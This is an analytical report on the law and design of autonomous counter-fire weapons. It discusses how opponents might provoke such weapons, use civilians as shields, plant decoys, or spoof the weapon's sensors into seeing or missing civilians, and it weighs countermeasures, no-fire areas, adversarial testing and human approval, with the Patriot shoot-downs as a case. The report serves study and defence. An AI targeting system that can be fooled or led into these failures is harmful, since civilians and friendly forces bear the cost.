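The strongest case against the opponent is therefore that it deliberately used the owner's weapon to kill civilians. Proving this would require evidence of intent, which the inquiries into Qana and al-Fakhura did not find. A breach of Article 58 is easier to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show only where the launcher was and that the crew could feasibly have put it somewhere else. But this would establish only that the opponent failed to protect the residents, which seems to understate the wrong if it arranged their deaths.

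### What the owner answers for

The owner's position can be worked through in the order in which the duties arise.

A rocket launcher counts as a military objective by nature, so the defensive weapon's owner may aim at it. But an attacker must verify the actual object because, as Sari notes, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a sensor has detected a launcher and not a lorry. States set different standards for how sure the attacker must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

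Sari reads the duty as continuing until the moment of the attack. Some weapons can keep checking their target. The Harpy, according to its manufacturer, breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. But a launcher reveals its position only when it fires, so a weapon that relies on the point of origin alone can't check whether the launcher is still there. If the launcher has driven off, the yard no longer contains a military objective.

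If a drone confirms that the launcher is still there, the owner must then compare the expected civilian harm with the concrete and direct military advantage of destroying it. Rule A leaves out the civilian harm. Under Rule A the weapon may happen to fire lawfully, for example at a launcher in an empty field, but nobody has made the assessment the law requires.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when someone should make it. In the ICRC's view, each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is switched on. They must also allow for foreseeable changes, including enemy attempts to deceive the weapon. This is very demanding for a counter-fire weapon because the opponent chooses the launch site, so the owner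 would have to assume that the next rocket will come from the most crowded yard in range.

Sari thinks the assessment can't be completed that early, because nobody can estimate how many people a strike will kill, or what it will achieve, until the weapon has selected a particular target. That leaves the owner three ways to comply. People can make the assessment after the weapon has found its target, which takes time. The weapon can make it, though almost everyone agrees that current AI can't make the contextual judgements required. Or the owner can program the weapon not to fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful. Rule B is a version of the second option. Lowering its threshold from 5 expected deaths to zero would turn it into the third.

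The disagreement hardly matters for Rule A, because an owner who switches on such a weapon beside a town has not made an adequate assessment beforehand or arranged for one to be made later.

Even if the harm would not be excessive, the owner must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Ezekannagha argues in the Lieber Institute article on counter-fire that the law accepts fewer precautions when there is little time, as long as commanders judge in good faith. But the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't itself justify skipping precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a human crew could have spent two minutes checking the yard, an owner can't remove the crew and then claim there was no time. An owner whose interceptors stop most of the rockets would have an even weaker excuse, since waiting puts its soldiers at less risk.

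Ezekannagha also asks whether commanders still act in good faith if they fail to use software the army has given them to reduce uncertainty. An owner who has a map marking the building as residential but never connects it to the weapon would have trouble explaining why. The US Law of War Manual already lists checking a location against no-strike lists as an example of a feasible precaution.

In the worked example, Rule B allowed twenty shots with 4 expected deaths each, or 80 in all. The ICRC would generally have the owner judge each strike separately, but it accepts that when several strikes form one operation, such as the destruction of an air-defence network, the owner may assess the advantage of each in light of the whole. An owner might argue that every launcher destroyed is part of a single campaign to stop the rockets. But the ICRC insists that the operation must be a finite event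 with defined limits, so a weapon left switched on for months would not qualify.

### Do people used as shields count in full?

Lawyers widely agree that civilians forced to act as shields remain civilians. Kwik, citing the US Law of War Manual, notes that an attacker may not justify a disproportionate attack by shifting responsibility for the excess deaths to the side that used the shields. Lawyers disagree about whether these deaths should count as much as other civilian deaths when the attacker judges whether the expected harm is excessive.

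The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein has argued that attackers should have some leeway, because an opponent who uses shields makes higher casualties unavoidable. Britain's 2004 military manual likewise treats the defender's conduct as a factor in the attacker's favour. The main reason for this view is that a full count rewards the opponent for breaking the law. Under Rule B, the opponent gets +3 by launching from the yard, compared with −3 in the open field.

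Those who want to count the residents in full answer that the residents have done nothing to lose their protection. Article 51(8) explicitly preserves the attacker's duties towards them, and counting them for less would punish them for someone else's crime.

Lawyers disagree about when people who volunteer as shields lose their protection. Some think that a person who deliberately stands in front of a launcher is taking part in the fighting and loses protection while doing so. Others think this is true only if the person physically gets in the attacker's way. The US manual lets commanders take the use of voluntary shields into account. None of this should affect people who were at home when a truck pulled into their yard, but a weapon that counts people cannot distinguish them from volunteers.

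The worked example suggests that discounting the deaths of shielded civilians could give some opponents a reason to provoke fire. Suppose the owner counts each shielded civilian as half. With 8 expected deaths in the yard, firing is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the owner, so the weapon fires. An opponent who wanted protection and gains nothing from deaths gets −3 and has a reason to stop using yards. But an opponent who gains 1 from each death gets 8 − 3 = 5, more than the 3 it got from shielding. With these numbers, such an opponent can gain more from provocation than from shielding whenever the owner counts each civilian at less than about 0.83.

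A discount deters opponents who are hiding behind civilians but rewards those who want the civilians dead. An owner rarely knows which kind of opponent it is facing. The law doesn't treat proportionality as a calculation like this, but a commander who regularly applies a discount would create the same incentives.

### Civilians who are not there

If the owner does count civilians, the opponent has a reason to fake them. Kwik considers a weapon that holds its fire when it detects too many people near its target. An opponent makes it "hallucinate" dozens of civilians on a roof. Under Rule B, the opponent could also make the weapon detect civilians around a launcher in an empty field.

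Kwik is initially inclined to think this isn't shielding, because the ban is meant to protect real people and none are present here. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live next to an arms depot, but admits there are reasonable arguments for either position.

Feeding the system a false picture might be perfidy, which means abusing an enemy's respect for the law, for example by pretending to be a civilian. The Protocol bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Kwik thinks a machine cannot be deceived in the sense the rule intends, since it merely carries out its programming, although one could see the weapon as an extension of its owner. The argument for perfidy is stronger if the false picture leads a human operator to cancel the shot, and stronger still if the opponent specifically meant the system to see civilians, rather than just to stop it from seeing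 a target.

On this view, the same trick could be lawful against an automatic weapon and perfidious against one with an operator, which is a little odd. Perfidy is banned because it makes soldiers less willing to respect people who really are protected. An owner whose weapon has been fooled a few times by fake crowds may set it to give less weight to its count of people, or to stop counting, even though the next crowd may be real. The owner may do this whether or not an operator was watching the screen.

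If the trick is neither shielding nor perfidy, it is probably a lawful ruse of war, like a dummy tank. The law allows a great deal of deception, and faking the presence of bystanders is less harmful than using real ones as shields.

Kwik's reasoning about foreseeable harm would make hiding real civilians from the weapon an attack by the opponent, even though his table generally does not count false negatives as attacks. He has in mind an opponent who hides its own soldiers, which makes the weapon fire less, but under Rule B a weapon that overlooks the residents fires more. If the opponent wanted the residents dead, the act would belong in the same category as the printed bags. It also fits Kwik's scheme more easily than the original launcher case, because here the opponent has actually made the weapon misread the scene.

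### Official rules and proposals

American policy does not ban a weapon of this kind. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Sari, writing in 2026, still cites the January 2023 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this review some supervised systems that intercept attacks on bases and crewed vehicles. A weapon that fires at launchers doesn't intercept attacks, so it would probably need the review.

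The ICRC wants a treaty with firmer limits that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps learning after activation, and starts firing into yards sooner because it is rewarded for each launcher it hits, would very likely fall under the second prohibition.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as enemy weapons, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They would also face limits on where and for how long they operate and how many strikes they can make. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. The ICRC says most existing autonomous weapons are already used in roughly this way.

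The limit on targets would not protect the residents, since a rocket launcher is military by nature wherever it is parked. The limit on places would protect them, because the owner could not use the weapon around an apartment building at all. In the worked example this is Rule B with a threshold of zero, and an opponent gains nothing from provocation as long as the owner knows where the civilians are. The opponent would still benefit from shielding, because it would know that launching from a town was safe from automatic fire, though not from fire ordered by people.

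Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Sari examines the June 2026 version of a draft text by the treaty's expert group. The draft says that the use of autonomous weapons must comply with the law of war, that human judgement and control are needed to ensure this, and that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But it doesn't specify which parts of choosing and verifying a target a machine may carry out. Sari thinks the draft could mean either that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable if the result complies with the law, or that people must always make the legal assessments themselves. An owner who wanted to automate counter-fire would need to know which interpretation applies.

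The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged them to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. The organisations blamed earlier deadlock on states that had exploited the convention's consensus rule. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

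Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to less than that, giving the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument without committing anyone to binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

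Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, so a binding protocol is still possible. The group is due to finish its work in 2028.

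## Countermeasures in design and in rules of fire

A weapon's owner can change its targeting rule without a treaty. The African Union's force in Somalia changed its rule for return fire in 2011, after years of shelling crowded districts of the capital, Mogadishu. Human crews fired the force's weapons, but the case closely resembles the apartment-building example.

### Return fire at Bakara Market

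The African Union Mission in Somalia (AMISOM) arrived in March 2007 to protect a weak transitional government, and was soon fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for control of Mogadishu. *The African Union Mission in Somalia and Civilian Protection Challenges* (Williams, 2013) describes a typical exchange from 2009 and 2010. Al-Shabaab fighters fired a couple of mortar rounds at AMISOM from Bakara Market and withdrew. AMISOM fired back with heavy weapons, although its troops could not quickly locate the mortars or see where their own shells landed. Al-Shabaab then announced that the shells had killed civilians. AMISOM either denied it or accused al-Shabaab of keeping people in the market by force for this purpose. Fighters also fired from converted Toyota minibuses and drove off before AMISOM fired back.

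In October 2009, militants shelled the airport and the peacekeepers fired back. Medical workers told VOA that most of the dead and wounded were inside Bakara Market.

Williams infers that AMISOM's return fire was "likely automated at pre-set targets". There is no sign that a machine made the decision to fire, so this probably means that crews had worked out in advance how to hit certain places and fired at them whenever shells came in. Their rule was cruder than Rule A, which directs return fire at the calculated origin of the incoming shell.

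Williams also writes that al-Shabaab used human shields and forced civilians to stay in dangerous areas so that AMISOM would cause more harm. That is a much clearer finding of provocation than anything in the inquiries into Qana or al-Fakhura. But Williams relied heavily on confidential interviews with AMISOM personnel and experts connected to the mission, and AMISOM's spokesman was already blaming those who "provoke those situations" to VOA in July 2010. Human Rights Watch and CIVIC, an organisation that works to reduce civilian harm in war, did document al-Shabaab refusing to let civilians leave the places it fired from, but a group might do that either to draw fire or to deter it.

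The return fire seems to have helped al-Shabaab, whatever the group intended. In internal reports from 2010, the African Union warned that AMISOM would lose the Somali people's support if indiscriminate shelling continued, according to the Associated Press' *African Union troops in Somalia not protecting civilians*. Some former al-Shabaab fighters said they had taken up arms against AMISOM partly out of hatred or a desire for revenge over its bombardments. The shelling had neither defeated al-Shabaab nor destroyed its heavy weapons.

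### The 2011 policy

CIVIC and a retired British general, Roger Lane, helped AMISOM write a new policy on indirect fire (mortars, artillery and rockets aimed at targets the crew can't see). AMISOM endorsed it in spring 2011. *Somalia, AMISOM's Indirect Fire Policy*, by Piperides, Omari and colleagues, reproduces extracts, which set out three steps called "avoid, attribute and amend".

AMISOM's policy required it to mark hospitals, schools, residential areas, markets, places of worship and camps for displaced people as no-fire zones. A public gathering that posed no threat became a temporary no-fire zone. As a rule, AMISOM would no longer fire back at mortars and artillery inside population centres. Crews could fire 107 mm rockets only one at a time, recording the effect of each before firing another. The policy also called for a tool to estimate civilian harm before firing and a review after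 each incident. It made an exception for extreme self-defence.

AMISOM also planned to make launching harder by seizing and holding the ground that the mortars fired from. Its troops would use long-range rifles where they could, because a rifle endangers fewer bystanders than a mortar.

The other two steps applied after a strike. To attribute harm, AMISOM would compare reports of shelling with a log of its own fire, then either apologise or refute the accusation. To make amends, it would help the people it had hurt. Both steps could reduce what an opponent gains from each death. Until early 2011, AMISOM had paid compensation only once, giving nearly $8,000 for some camels its troops had killed. This deeply offended people whose relatives had died in the shelling.

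### What the results show

According to CIVIC, Human Rights Watch reported in August 2011 that indiscriminate shelling appeared to have diminished, possibly because of the no-fire zones. Walter Lotze and Yvonne Kasumba, who worked for the African Union, wrote in Conflict Trends (2012) that the UN and other organisations saw the same improvement by the end of 2011. Sahr Muhammedally of CIVIC states in the International Review of the Red Cross' *War in cities* (2016) that the limits on return fire reduced civilian harm, but cites Lotze and Kasumba for this. The evidence for success therefore comes largely from people connected with the force or the policy. Muhammedally adds that there is no public record of how many civilians AMISOM killed, so the claim cannot be checked against public casualty figures.

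The timing also makes the claim harder to assess. Al-Shabaab withdrew from Mogadishu in August 2011, only a few months after AMISOM endorsed the policy, and with the front line gone, shelling would have decreased whatever the policy. Human Rights Watch recorded frequent indiscriminate counter-attacks during the fighting between February and May, notably around Bakara Market. A Somali human rights organisation estimated that about 1,400 civilians died in Mogadishu in the first half of 2011, compared with 2,200 in all of 2010. By these estimates the death rate rose, though they include people killed by every side.

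Accusations against AMISOM are a poor substitute for casualty figures. In February 2010, the mission arranged for three companies to improve its public communications. Williams found that reports accusing AMISOM of harming civilians had declined dramatically within a year, before the new policy existed.

AMISOM received no extra money to carry out the policy, and none of the drones or weapon-tracking equipment that would have helped it find the mortars. It added the policy to its rules of engagement only in mid-2012. The UN Security Council called for a casualty tracking cell in February 2012, but a CIVIC team sent to help set one up met so much resistance that it left without finishing its assessment. The cell began work in 2015. Rupesinghe, in *The Civilian Casualty Tracking Analysis and Response Cell*, found that the cell had trouble getting information from different parts of the force,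 had no fund for compensation and received too little priority.

The policy probably saved some lives, because a force that stops shelling a market will kill fewer people in it. The available evidence can't show how many lives. It also can't establish what al-Shabaab wanted, because its fighters left the city before anyone could observe how they adapted.

Commanders of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan used a different kind of restriction, a series of orders limiting the use of certain weapons, especially air strikes, near civilians. Muhammedally cites UN counts that attributed 573 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2009 and 324 in 2012, even though more foreign troops had arrived in between. Training and tactics also changed, so the orders alone don't explain the decline. But the decline itself is much easier to establish than in Mogadishu, because the UN mission in Afghanistan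 recorded deaths every year.

### From counter-fire to interception in Iraq

American forces in Iraq faced a similar problem but, unlike AMISOM, could intercept incoming rounds. Insurgents would fire a few rounds at a base from among houses and leave, or set a rocket on a timer and leave before it launched. Counter-fire would then endanger the neighbours with little chance of hitting the crew. Interception avoids this problem because it works the same way wherever the round comes from. The Army began installing C-RAM guns at its bases in 2005. Their shells destroy themselves in the air if they miss, which reduces the danger to the city below.

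The move away from counter-fire was partial. The guns protected only some large bases and the Green Zone, the government district in Baghdad, while other bases relied on warnings and concrete shelters. American forces kept locating launch sites and attacking crews when commanders thought they could do so safely.

In spring 2008, militias in Sadr City fired large numbers of rockets at the Green Zone despite the guns defending it. American and Iraqi troops built a concrete wall across the southern part of the district to push the crews out of range, while helicopters and drones attacked them. Drone operators sometimes watched a crew launch and followed it before striking. The Americans had not solved the problem by adding interceptors, and many civilians died in the fighting.

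Interception and counter-fire were more separate by 2020, when Iran-backed militias were firing rockets at American sites. Guns at the embassy engaged the rockets, and when the United States retaliated, it usually did so a day or more later with air strikes on militia facilities. Officials could choose targets away from the launch site, which made it much harder for a rocket crew to decide where the American response would land. No reliable public count exists of how often interceptors led commanders to hold back counter-fire, so the safer conclusion is that interception took over part of the job of counter-fire rather than replacing it.

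### Interception and a price on civilian harm

An owner who builds an autonomous weapon can copy the Iraqi arrangement by letting it intercept rockets but never fire at launch sites. The opponent then can't provoke return fire from the weapon, and gains nothing by using civilians as shields or placing dummy launchers on the ground. The opponent can adapt by sending decoys through the air or firing more rockets than the defence can stop. If a large salvo cuts the interception rate from 90% to 50%, each launch in the worked example is worth 1.5 to the opponent instead of 0.3.

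If the owner also wants to destroy launchers, it can make the weapon subtract a cost for expected civilian deaths, as in Rule B. This limits provocation but makes shielding more attractive. The weapon has to estimate the deaths from something, and without a camera it might use what the owner knows about the building. Suppose 20 people live near the yard, each is at home half the time in the daytime, and the return fire would kill 40% of those at home. The expected number of deaths is then

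$$20 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 4,$$

which is below Rule B's limit of 5, so the weapon fires. At night, when each person has a 90% chance of being at home, the estimate rises to 7.2 and the weapon holds its fire. An opponent who wanted deaths could launch at midday on a public holiday, when most families are at home but the weapon still uses its ordinary daytime figure.

### No-fire areas

A hard no-fire area is simpler. The owner draws a boundary, and the weapon never fires at a point inside it, however valuable the target. A no-strike list does the same for individual buildings. Neither requires the weapon to count people, so an opponent can't get it to fire on a protected place by hiding the people there.

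A no-fire area prevents an opponent from drawing fire into it as long as the weapon locates the target correctly and the map is right. But the map will have gaps, and an opponent could launch beside a place where people gather that nobody has marked, such as a temporary market or a row of tents. The owner should also measure the distance from the edge of the protected place and add a margin for stray shells. By Israel's account, its officers failed to measure from the edge at Qana.

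The owner can reduce such gaps by marking where firing is allowed instead of where it is forbidden. The weapon would then fire only into areas that someone had recently checked and found empty, and an unmapped village would be safe by default. This makes the weapon less useful in a densely populated region, where few areas would qualify. The owner also has to keep checking, because people may return to a field that was empty last week.

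### Second sensors and doubt

To make the weapon harder to fool with decoys and spoofing, the owner can require two independent sensors to agree before it fires. If an opponent has a 20% chance of fooling each sensor, and the chances really are independent, it has a 4% chance of fooling both. But two cameras running the same software may fail together, and then the second adds almost no protection. The same trick is less likely to fool both a radar and a camera.

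Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the weapon easier to stop. If each sensor independently detects a real launcher 90% of the time, both detect it only 81% of the time, and an opponent can prevent a shot by hiding from either one. Checking with the second sensor also takes time, during which the launcher may leave.

A second sensor does not help against provocation if it also looks for the launcher, because the launcher is really there. It protects the residents better if it looks for people. A drone with a camera might show children in the yard, although it would probably miss anyone indoors. The owner could program the weapon to fire only if the first sensor detects a launcher and the second detects no sign of civilians, but this would encourage the opponent to shelter among civilians or fake their presence.

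Suppose the second sensor has no clear view, and the owner believes there is an even chance that the building is empty or that return fire would kill eight people. The expected number of deaths is four, so Rule B allows the shot. A rule to hold fire when there is uncertainty would prevent it, along with some shots at poor decoys and some that spoofing would otherwise cause.

An opponent can respond by obscuring the scene. It might launch under cover of smoke or jam the camera, and then it wouldn't need real civilians to protect the launcher. This is better for residents than being used as shields, but it puts the owner's soldiers in more danger because more launchers survive.

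### Limits, chance and variety

Limits on rounds, area and time reduce the damage when the other safeguards fail. In the worked example, Rule B allowed any number of shots that were each expected to kill 4 people. If the weapon had to stop after three such shots until an officer reviewed them, those shots would kill 12 people on average before the review. But an opponent could use up the three shots with decoys or cheap launchers and then begin its main attack.

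Area and time limits have a precedent in the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, an American weapon designed to search for its own ground targets. It passed its tests but never entered service. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who explained that officials worried about hitting the wrong things, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. A shorter mission in a smaller area gives the opponent less opportunity to change what the weapon will find.

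The owner could also have the weapon decide at random whether to fire. As the worked example showed, this can deter launches from the open field but not from the yard, so it makes sense only where the owner would be willing to fire every time. The weapon should make the random draw only after every other check has allowed the shot. The opponent can still estimate the odds by launching repeatedly.

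Feldman and colleagues' proposal to use several different models across a fleet makes it harder for an opponent to defeat every weapon with one trick. However, variety could help an opponent who needs only one weapon to make a terrible mistake. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of falling for a particular trick. If ten weapons share one model, there is a 10% chance that the trick works on them. If they use ten different models, and the opponent can try it on all of them, the chance that at least one falls for it is

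$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Variety is therefore more useful for keeping a base defended than for making sure that no weapon in the fleet fires on civilians. The owner also has to test ten models instead of one.

### Testing with an opponent

American policy already requires some adversarial testing. Deveraux quotes the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires them to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Ordinary testing on random scenarios can't establish this, because an opponent will look for the scenarios in which the weapon fails. If a weapon behaves correctly in 300 random scenarios, its owner can be about 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios of that kind.

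DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on this for several years. Its GARD programme developed defences against attempts to deceive machine learning, along with tools for evaluating those defences. A newer programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to assess them under realistic conditions. Another, ASIMOV, is developing ways to measure how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military scenarios.

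A test team that only tries to deceive the software would miss attacks that provoke the weapon into killing residents. In a simulation, the owner could use two teams, one that scores points for every resident the weapon kills and another that scores points for every launcher that survives. With both, the owner could see whether a change that stopped one manoeuvre had made another more effective. The owner would have to repeat the tests after every important change, because in the Go experiments new attackers often beat defences that had stopped the old ones.

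| Measure | Provocation | Shielding | Decoys | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception only | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks dummy launchers, not airborne decoys | Little effect |
| Cost for civilian harm | Limits | Encourages | Little effect | Gives a reason to fake or hide people |
| No-fire areas | Blocks inside the boundary | Encourages | No effect outside the boundary | Harder, because no count is needed |
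| Second sensor looking for the launcher | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces false targets, but makes hiding easier |
| Second sensor looking for people | Reduces | Encourages | Little effect | Makes hiding people harder |
| Holding fire when uncertain | Reduces | Encourages | Reduces | Reduces false targets, but rewards jamming |
| Limits on rounds, area and time | Caps the harm | Little effect | Caps the waste | Caps the harm |
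| Random responses | Fewer shots, but still profitable | Little effect | Fewer wasted shots | Little effect |
| Varied models | No effect | No effect | Reduces fleet-wide failures | Reduces fleet-wide failures |
| Adversarial testing | Can reveal | Can reveal | Can reveal | Can reveal |

### Protecting civilians without protecting launchers

Every condition that stops the weapon from firing near civilians also gives an opponent a place to shelter. The owner can't solve this by choosing a better threshold, because at any threshold the opponent can launch from somewhere the weapon won't fire.

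Even if the condition is secret, the opponent can learn a good deal about it by launching from different places. Secrecy can also endanger residents when the opponent wants return fire. A crew hoping to get residents killed has no reason to try if everyone knows that the weapon never fires into housing. When the policy is secret, the crew may keep trying, which leaves residents at risk from any mistake. An owner with a firm ban on firing into populated areas therefore has a good reason to announce it. Announcing a numerical limit like Rule B's, however, could help an opponent look for a site just below it.

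A more promising approach is to make the shelter less valuable. Interception does this directly, because a sheltered launcher is worth little if it rarely hits anything. AMISOM's policy proposed seizing the ground that launch crews used, which removes the shelter but requires soldiers to fight for that ground. In Sadr City, the wall pushed crews out of range without requiring troops to occupy the whole district.

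The owner can also let the launcher leave and destroy it later, somewhere empty. Suppose the opponent launches from the yard, the weapon holds its fire, and the owner has a probability $r$ of following the launcher and hitting it away from civilians. With the expensive launcher, the opponent's gain is

$$3 - 10r,$$

so using the yard stops being worthwhile once $r$ exceeds 30%. If the owner also intercepts 90% of the rockets, the launch is worth only $0.3 - 10r$, and a 3% chance of catching the launcher later is enough. With the cheap launcher, which costs the opponent only 1, the owner would need interception and a chance above 30%.

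This combination discourages shielding without rewarding provocation. It requires constant surveillance, though, and a drone may lose a minibus in city traffic or follow the wrong one. The crew may also park in another yard and wait. But the owner no longer has to decide within two minutes and can choose where to fire.

### Limits that neither side can fool

These conditions work only if the owner makes sure that nobody can switch them off or trick them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem between states, asking how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an adversary has attacked.

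Both sides would have reasons to deceive such a weapon. Its operator could fake an attack to unlock it for a first strike, and an adversary could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest point out that this could also spoil negotiations over the conditions for unlocking the weapon, since each government would favour conditions it privately knew how to exploit.

A counter-fire weapon already fires only after an attack. That might reassure a rival who fears a surprise strike, but it doesn't protect the residents, because an opponent planning a provocation can meet the condition by launching a real rocket.

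Patell and Guest think that geographical limits would be easier to secure, because a machine only has to determine its own location, whereas deciding whether someone has attacked requires it to interpret a complicated situation. For a counter-fire weapon, the equivalent question is whether the point of origin falls inside a no-fire area. This is a good argument for hard boundaries around homes even if the owner also has software that estimates civilian harm, because an opponent who manipulated the estimate still couldn't get the weapon to fire across the boundary.

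The owner's own people may also weaken the limits. A commander whose base is under rocket fire may want to move the boundary or mark the building as empty. If the people who want to fire can change the limit on their own, it won't restrain them for long. Patell and Guest make this point about governments, but it also applies to local commanders.

### Rules for the people who use the weapon

Two recent proposals from American officers concern the units that would operate such systems. Neither comes with data on whether it reduces civilian harm.

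In the second part of the Lieber Institute article on counter-fire, Ezekannagha recommends five procedures for units using AI to support their decisions. Units should regularly check that the system's databases, assumptions and communication links are current. Commanders should name a person at each level who is responsible for keeping the system up to date. Operators should learn how the system handles distinction and proportionality, and how to recognise bad inputs. Units should specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists, estimates of civilian harm and the logic that matches weapons to targets. They should also train and certify their teams repeatedly, with exercises that test legal judgement as well as equipment.

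The first procedure might have caught an error like the misplaced map pin that Israel reported at Qana. The fourth would make it harder for a commander under pressure to redraw a boundary alone. None of the five would stop an opponent from launching beside people who aren't on any list, but the exercises could include someone who tries this.

Ezekannagha also argues that operators must be able to edit the fire command the system produces, because otherwise the software effectively makes the legal decision, even if a person formally approves it. An officer who can only accept or reject a mortar strike might accept it, when an editable command would have let the officer switch to a more precise weapon or wait. These arguments concern systems that advise people, and would need adapting for a weapon that fires by itself.

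In a monograph published by the US Army War College in January 2026, Deveraux argues that debates about autonomous weapons pay too much attention to the last seconds before a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so Deveraux thinks policy should set out what they must do beforehand. The proposed rules cover certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

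Deveraux proposes training and certifying specialists to plan for and operate these weapons. A commander could launch one once certified staff had planned a lawful attack, but more controversial weapons would need more senior approval. Restrictions would include a checklist of flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Units would investigate unintended attacks and report them to a shared database, much as the military already does for aviation accidents.

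In one of Deveraux's imagined missions, the weapon hunts long-range rocket launchers in areas that planners choose because they suspect the enemy has launchers there. It might recognise a launcher by its rocket pod. If it finds none within its limits, it can return to base or destroy itself. An opponent has less control over this weapon than over counter-fire, because a rocket launched from an apartment building outside the search area wouldn't draw the weapon there. The opponent could still park a launcher beside civilians inside the area.

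Deveraux suggests that the Defense Department could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. Such a ban would have ruled out al-Shabaab's minibuses as targets, which shows that it could protect many civilians but also spare many launchers. Deveraux generally prefers restrictions tailored to each mission, because sweeping ones would make the weapons less useful.

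The proposal is weakest where an opponent can influence how strictly the owner applies the rules. Deveraux writes that a planned attack in an area where civilians might die requires a high level of certainty, but that less is needed when enemy forces are overwhelming a position. This is understandable from the defenders' side, but an opponent could loosen the rule by attacking harder, then launch from the yard when the owner had lowered its standard.

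Accountability may also be difficult. Deveraux expects that many strikes in the launcher-hunting mission would go unobserved and that units might struggle to assess the damage in time. If nobody inspects the strike site afterwards, any deaths there won't appear in the database, and the weapon's owner won't learn that the targeting rule needs changing.

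## Evidence on human approval as a safeguard

An owner could also have a person approve every shot. People approved the fire at Qana and al-Fakhura, and civilians still died, so human approval does not guarantee civilians' safety. Whether it would protect the residents of the apartment building depends on what the person approving the shot can see and what they can do about it.

### Three roles for a person

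Scharre separates three roles that people can have in an attack. An essential operator performs a task the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. A moral agent judges whether destroying the target is worth the harm to others. A fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

The American officer who steered a weapon away from a church in Serbia in 1999 filled all three roles within seconds. The officer guided the weapon, judged that a suspected radar didn't justify hitting a church, and abandoned an attack that had seemed reasonable when the crew launched the weapon at coordinates from headquarters.

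Automation can take over one role and leave the others to people. A GPS-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but the crew can still act as moral agents and fail-safes if they can see the target and the bomb accepts an abort command. The C-RAM operator, who authorises the gun to fire but doesn't aim it, is mainly a fail-safe. Someone approving shots at the yard would have to act as a moral agent, because a weapon that an opponent provokes into firing is working properly.

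In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to headquarters. He could not see the launch sites, but he thought it implausible that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. A launch from the yard would be plausible and real, so the same scepticism might not stop the shot.

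### The Patriot shoot-downs

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft while a person was operating the system each time.

In late March, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. An electronic identification system should have shown that the aircraft was friendly, but it failed, as it often had in training. The battery needed human approval to fire. The operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, and the missile killed both crew members. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies.

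The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the operator switched it from standby to ready. But the battery was also set to fire automatically, so this amounted to an order to shoot. The operator either didn't know about the setting or had forgotten it. The battery fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

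Accounts differ on what the battery detected. Scharre describes a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and says investigators never established why the missile hit the aircraft. In a study of human control over autonomous weapons, the American research organisation CNA (2018) says the system mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. It reports that an early-warning plane was tracking the jet as friendly, but the Patriot operator hadn't been monitoring the available information and didn't examine the track before switching modes. In both accounts, the operator acted on the system's classification without checking it against anything else.

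Patriots fired at 11 targets during the campaign, so these two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. They were a much smaller share of the opportunities for such a mistake. The Army had deployed 60 batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force put the possible encounters between them in the millions. Neither shoot-down involved enemy deception, but an opponent who knew how to recreate the conditions wouldn't have to wait for them to occur by chance.

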